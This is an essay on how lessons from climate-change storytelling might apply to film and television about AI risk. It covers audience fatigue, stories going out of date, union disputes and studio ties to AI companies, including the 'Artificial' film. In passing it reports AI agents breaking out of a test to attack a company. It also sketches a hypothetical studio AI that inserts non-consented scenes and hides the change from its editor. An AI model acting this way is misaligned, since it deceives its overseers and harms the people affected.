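Some advocates fear that decades of climate warnings have left people too worn out to listen to another group announcing a catastrophe. *Notes from the other existential risk* says that constant doomsday messages about the climate produced denial and helplessness. This is an experienced campaigner's judgement, and the essay gives no data for it.

Polls show little sign of general fatigue. Gallup found that 44% of Americans worried a great deal about climate change in March 2026, close to the highest level since 1989. People tired of warnings would be unlikely to say that the news underestimates the seriousness of climate change, but a record 44% said so, while 32% said the news exaggerates it.

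There is better evidence of hopelessness. Pew Research Center found that the share of Democrats who expect the world to do too little to avoid the worst effects of climate change rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026. This could be a reaction to the Trump administration's policies rather than to alarming stories. Vlasceanu's experiment in 63 countries tested gloomy messages more directly. Text meant to provoke negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention did, but it didn't make them work harder on the tree-planting task.

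Frightening stories may therefore get people talking without getting them to do anything difficult. If the same is true of AI, a terrifying film could still help a campaign get attention, as long as someone else gives viewers a next step. A series could include that step in its plot. When the scheduling system in the hospital drama harms patients, the junior doctor could find a regulator who listens, or learn that no regulator has the power to act and start asking why.

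### Will the story be out of date?

A studio film often takes two years or more from finished script to cinemas. *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* began filming in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and came out in May 2025 after delays that included the Hollywood strikes. By then, many viewers had been using chatbots for two years.

AI can change greatly in that time. Claude accounted for more than 90% of code contributions at Anthropic in September 2026, according to Mint. Anthropic put Claude's share of the code it merged before February 2025 in the low single digits. These are the company's own figures and may not measure exactly the same thing. They also don't mean that Claude does 90% of an engineer's job. But if a screenwriter had finished a realistic script about Anthropic's programmers in January 2025, its account of their working day would have been badly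 wrong by the time the film opened.

Climate writers rarely have to worry about a line going out of date, since one about unusually hot summers will still be true in three years. Specific targets can age badly, though. *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, and that campaigners had to explain themselves when 2024 became the first full year above it. A film that gives a date for the arrival of superhuman AI would run the same risk.

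Stories that depend on what AI can't do will probably age fastest. A detective who identifies a fake video by its badly drawn hands already looks old-fashioned. AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company in July 2026, so a plot about the first such attack is no longer speculative. A story about an AI given a badly chosen goal should last longer, because a more capable system can still pursue the wrong thing. HAL's conflict with the crew in *2001* still makes sense after more than half a century, although almost everything else about the film's computers has dated.

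Television and short films can also respond much faster. The makers of the animated comedy *South Park* often produce an episode in about a week, and they broadcast one about ChatGPT just over three months after the chatbot's release. A network drama can revise later episodes while earlier ones are on the air. Most streaming series can't, because they finish a whole season before releasing it. But a writer with a week to finish a script may not have time to consult two advisers who disagree.

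Stories about institutions age more slowly than stories about technology, but their details still change. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a commitment to pause development on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. A script that relied on that commitment would have been out of date once the company dropped it. A story will probably last longer if it uses only the underlying situation, in which a company promises to stop if a test goes badly, the test goes badly, and a manager asks whether it really counts. The writer can invent the company and leave the model unnamed, and the employee who refuses to change the test result will still make sense when the film comes out.

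## Does Hollywood have a different stake in AI than in climate change?

Generative AI, which produces text, images and video, could take work from the writers and actors whom advocates would approach. Studios use it to save money, and some have owners or investors that build AI or fund AI companies. Writers therefore have their own reasons to attack AI companies, while studios have reasons to stay on good terms with them. Few people in Hollywood had such a direct interest in climate change, though studios were not entirely neutral about that either.

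### What writers and actors fear

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, walked out that July. Reynolds (2023) says in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* that both unions saw AI as a "potentially existential threat". The unions meant a threat to their members' livelihoods, whereas safety researchers use "existential" for threats to humanity.

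The strikes won limits on using AI to write scripts and gave actors the right to consent to, and be paid for, the use of their likeness (Fortune, 2025). The writers' contract ran until May 2026. Both unions have since agreed new contracts, which World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) calls a betrayal. The site is hostile to the union leaderships, so its verdict is weak evidence of what most members think.

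Many writers now use the technology they picketed against. Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood warned young screenwriters about AI* (2026) describes how Justin Trevor Winters, a screenwriter and professor, used ChatGPT to find a one-line pitch for a new version of *Popeye*, which sold within weeks. Less than a year later he was on the picket line, and his students wanted to know why the industry was telling them not to use what he had taught them. Dara Resnik, who has written for *Jane the Virgin* and *Daredevil*, admitted in an essay that she uses AI "quietly and effectively", though not for work that someone has hired her to write. Others still refuse. Guillermo del Toro has said he would "rather die" than use AI on his films, according to Faber (2026), in *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?*

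The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt founded the Creators Coalition on AI in December 2025. Business Today's *‘Batman’ and ‘Robin’* lists Cate Blanchett, Margot Robbie, Octavia Spencer and the director Daniel Kwan among its signatories. Gordon-Levitt says he doesn't oppose the technology, but that private companies can't be the ones to decide how it develops. Ben Affleck also signed, and he sold his AI company, InterPositive, to Netflix for $587 million. The coalition's members therefore want a say in how the industry uses AI, and many would not support a ban.

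### Does fear for jobs lead to concern about catastrophe?

Understanding AI's *An AI “tsunami” is coming for Hollywood* reports that SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, a California bill about the most powerful AI models. This support is the best evidence that Hollywood's concern about AI can extend beyond its own work. The bill would have required developers to guard against mass casualties and keep the ability to shut their models down, but it would have done little for an actor worried about a digital double. More than 100 people in the entertainment industry also signed a letter asking the governor to approve the bill, but he vetoed it in September 2024.

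Two years later, the unions were less interested in the subject. When researchers at AI companies warned of extinction in September 2026, The Verge asked unions and studios for comment. SAG-AFTRA and the WGA's eastern branch replied, and entertainment unions urged the public to stay focused on what AI was already doing, according to an extract in Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026). Disney, Netflix, Amazon and Lionsgate did not reply.

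These responses are compatible. A union can easily endorse a safety bill, but its members pay it to protect their work, and it can't bargain with a studio over human extinction. Individual writers are freer to address catastrophe. Kwan, for example, was a producer of *The AI Doc*, the documentary about AI catastrophe.

A dispute about copyright can also widen into a demand for regulation. *To defeat the AI oligarchs, follow the artists* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) is a column by a novelist who sued Anthropic for pirating her books and won what she calls the largest copyright recovery in history. She describes a dinner in San Francisco where Gordon-Levitt told an audience of mostly technology executives that people should vote out politicians without strong positions on AI regulation. She also attended a retreat in September for about 40 authors, film-makers, YouTubers and labour organisers.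 But her next thriller is about originality, creativity and holding on to one's humanity, rather than loss of control.

Writers who already distrust AI companies will probably listen to an adviser on AI risk more readily than writers who had never considered the climate listened to Good Energy. They may also have a story in mind, and the easiest one for them to tell is about their own industry, like *The Comeback*. Such a story would again leave out loss of control.

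An adviser could try to join actors' concerns about consent and the problem of misalignment in one story. Suppose a studio tells an AI system to keep a series' audience from shrinking, and gives it a digital copy of the lead actress. The system finds that viewers stay longer when she appears in scenes that she refused to film. It starts inserting them, and hides the change from the editor who keeps taking them out. The actress is angry that she didn't consent, which is the issue the strikes were about, but the story becomes one about misalignment because nobody at the studio ordered the scenes.

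An adviser who has worked at an AI company may have trouble getting that far. A safety researcher would consider experience at Anthropic a credential, but a screenwriter may see someone from a company that took authors' books without permission.

### What studios gain from AI

Studios are connected to AI companies in several ways, only some of which give them a reason to avoid a story. Faber describes most of the deals below. Netflix has revealed that around 300 recent titles used generative AI, mainly in post-production for things like crowd scenes.

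| Studio | AI company | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon MGM Studios | OpenAI | Its parent company, Amazon, announced a $50 billion investment in February 2026 |
| Disney | OpenAI | A $1 billion deal in December 2025 to license characters, which collapsed three months later |
| Lionsgate | Runway | A partnership to make videos with AI trained on the studio's output |
| Netflix | InterPositive | Netflix bought the company, which develops film-making tools |
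| A24 | Google DeepMind | A $75 million deal in June 2026 to develop film-making tools |

A studio whose parent company owns part of OpenAI has an obvious reason to hesitate over a film that attacks OpenAI. Simply using AI, for example to add spectators to a stadium scene, gives a studio little reason to fear a film about a rogue machine.

The A24 deal angered many of the studio's fans, some of whom had taken its horror film *Backrooms* as a criticism of AI. A24 replied that it would rather have "a seat at the table" than be on the sidelines. Faber reports that Google will not get A24's library to train its models, and the Los Angeles Times says that the sum is similar to what earlier backers invested. Neither reports that Google will have any say over scripts.

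Google has also paid for stories directly. In 2025 it and Range Media Partners, a talent and production company, announced "AI on Screen", a programme of short films meant to offer a less nightmarish view of AI. The first two are *Sweetwater*, about a man who finds a hologram of his dead mother, and *Lucid*, about a couple who use a device to share a dream. The programme shows that a technology company can influence fiction without blocking other films, though a few shorts can't outweigh a century of robot villains.

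### The case of *Artificial*

*Artificial* dramatises the days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and then reinstated him. Luca Guadagnino directed it, and Andrew Garfield plays Altman. Amazon's studio was reportedly fast-tracking the project in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* (ABC News, 2026), Amazon signed its partnership with OpenAI in late February 2026. In June, Amazon MGM gave up the film, which had cost $40 million and was nearly complete. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Are This Fall’s Favorite Movie Villains* puts the gap at "just days", but it was more than three months.

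Amazon said that *Artificial* would "be better served if it were released by a different studio". It also praised Guadagnino and promised to help find the film another distributor, according to Film News' *Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI and Sam Altman movie Artificial finds a new home*. Loving (2026) reports in *Neon in Talks to Rescue Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial'* that Netflix and Focus Features passed on it. On 30 June, Neon, the independent distributor of *Parasite* and *Anora*, announced that it had bought the worldwide rights for an undisclosed price after a bidding process.

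Nobody has published evidence of why Amazon withdrew. Faber infers that it may have wanted to protect its relationship with OpenAI, because people at preview screenings said the film was unsympathetic to Altman and made a hero of Ilya Sutskever, who helped remove him. LiFO's *Η Neon ανέλαβε την ταινία του Λούκα Γκουαντανίνο* notes that Amazon has never officially connected the two decisions. My Big Plunge's *Neon Acquires Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Drama ‘Artificial’ After Amazon MGM Exit* says Amazon denied a connection, but the Associated Press report contains no such denial.

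The inference is reasonable. Amazon knew what the film was about when it took on the project, and studios seldom abandon a film that is almost finished. The motive is also plausible, because a 0.1% fall in the value of a $50 billion investment would cost Amazon $50 million, more than the film's whole budget. But having this incentive doesn't prove that Amazon acted on it. Amazon may have disliked the film or doubted that it would make money, particularly after other films about AI had done badly.

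The other studios' refusals can support either explanation. If companies without a large stake in OpenAI didn't want the film, Amazon may simply have made a commercial judgement. However, Moviepilot's *Amazon und Elon Musk wollen nicht, dass ihr diesen KI-Film* reports, citing The Hollywood Reporter, that buyers gave "political concerns" as one of their reasons. Elon Musk is also a character in the film, so distributors might have worried about offending him as well as OpenAI.

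The film is still due to be released despite Amazon's withdrawal. Faber says Amazon had planned to release it in early 2027, whereas Neon has scheduled it for 25 December 2026. Critics had seen it by October, when *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future* (Zacharek, 2026) praised it. Altman, who had seen only the trailer, said the film looked like "an awful movie", according to *Hollywood turns on big tech* (Sottile, 2026).

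### Has Hollywood stopped criticising technology companies?

In *Hollywood declares war against tech oligarchs*, Waxman counts six films and series within a few months of late 2026 that attack Silicon Valley. This suggests that technology companies cannot reliably suppress criticism.

| Title | Main target | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *The Social Reckoning* | Mark Zuckerberg | A leak about the harm Facebook's platforms did to young users |
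| *You Can See Everything* | Elizabeth Holmes | The days before she went to prison for fraud |
| *Musk* | Elon Musk | His companies, private life and political influence |
| *Cupertino* | Large technology companies | Two lawyers who take them on |
| *The Altruists* | Sam Bankman-Fried | The $8 billion collapse of his cryptocurrency business |
| *Artificial* | Sam Altman | His dismissal and return |

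Some of these productions come from companies with technology interests of their own, which a simple claim of suppression can't explain. Netflix made *The Altruists*. *Cupertino* is on CBS, which belongs to Paramount. David Ellison runs Paramount with backing from his father Larry, a co-founder of the software company Oracle.

A weaker claim could still be true, because nobody can count the films that writers never pitched. Faber mentions planned features about Musk and Peter Thiel that seem to have stalled, but he doesn't know why, and many projects stall for ordinary reasons. The Ellisons' influence may also grow, because Paramount is trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery. Twelve state attorneys general have sued to stop the deal, and a trial is due in March, according to *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, an article in The Contrarian by an opponent of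 the deal.

The larger problem for AI advocates is that five of the six titles concern fraud, political power, harm to young people or other corporate conduct. The sixth, *Artificial*, comes closest to AI catastrophe because it is about who controls a leading AI company and includes Geoffrey Hinton as a character. But Guadagnino has spoken about it mainly in terms of a small oligarchy with "truly radical control", which is a fear about powerful people more than about machines.

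In Marketplace's *Hollywood brings Big Tech's drama to the big screen* (2026), the historian Joe Street says that films about technology executives went from young and quirky in the 2010s to dark and consequential. Audiences who have seen the darker films may readily believe that an AI company would hide a failed safety test. But a film about a greedy executive implies that a decent one would solve the problem, which leaves out the risks from companies rushing to beat their competitors and from misaligned AI.

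*The Altruists* could even hurt the advocates. Before his downfall, Bankman-Fried funded work on AI risk, and he belonged to effective altruism, a movement that still supports much of that work. Viewers may come away more suspicious of wealthy people who say they are saving humanity.

### Is climate change so different?

Studios have interests in climate change too. A big-budget film causes about 3,400 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions on average, according to a 2021 estimate by the Sustainable Production Alliance, an industry group. A studio that releases a climate film can therefore look hypocritical, much as A24 did when it made a deal with Google after releasing *Backrooms*. Television networks also sell advertising to carmakers and oil companies.

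Some owners have also had energy interests. General Electric, which made gas turbines and oil-industry equipment, controlled the NBC network for 25 years. State investment funds from Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi and Qatar were among the backers of Paramount's December 2025 bid for Warner Bros. Discovery. If the takeover succeeds, the combined company could have reasons to be careful about both oil and AI.

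The difference is greatest for writers, because AI threatens their jobs, while climate change threatens them only as it threatens everyone else. Climate advocates had to interest writers in a subject they had overlooked. AI advocates would meet writers who already have a grievance about AI and may want help with that rather than to discuss catastrophe.

A studio's stake in a story depends largely on whether the story names a real company. A line about a heatwave never threatened General Electric when it owned NBC, and a story about an invented AI company is unlikely to threaten Amazon's investment in OpenAI. Amazon MGM released *Mercy*, which features an AI judge, in January 2026, five months before it gave up *Artificial*, a film about OpenAI.
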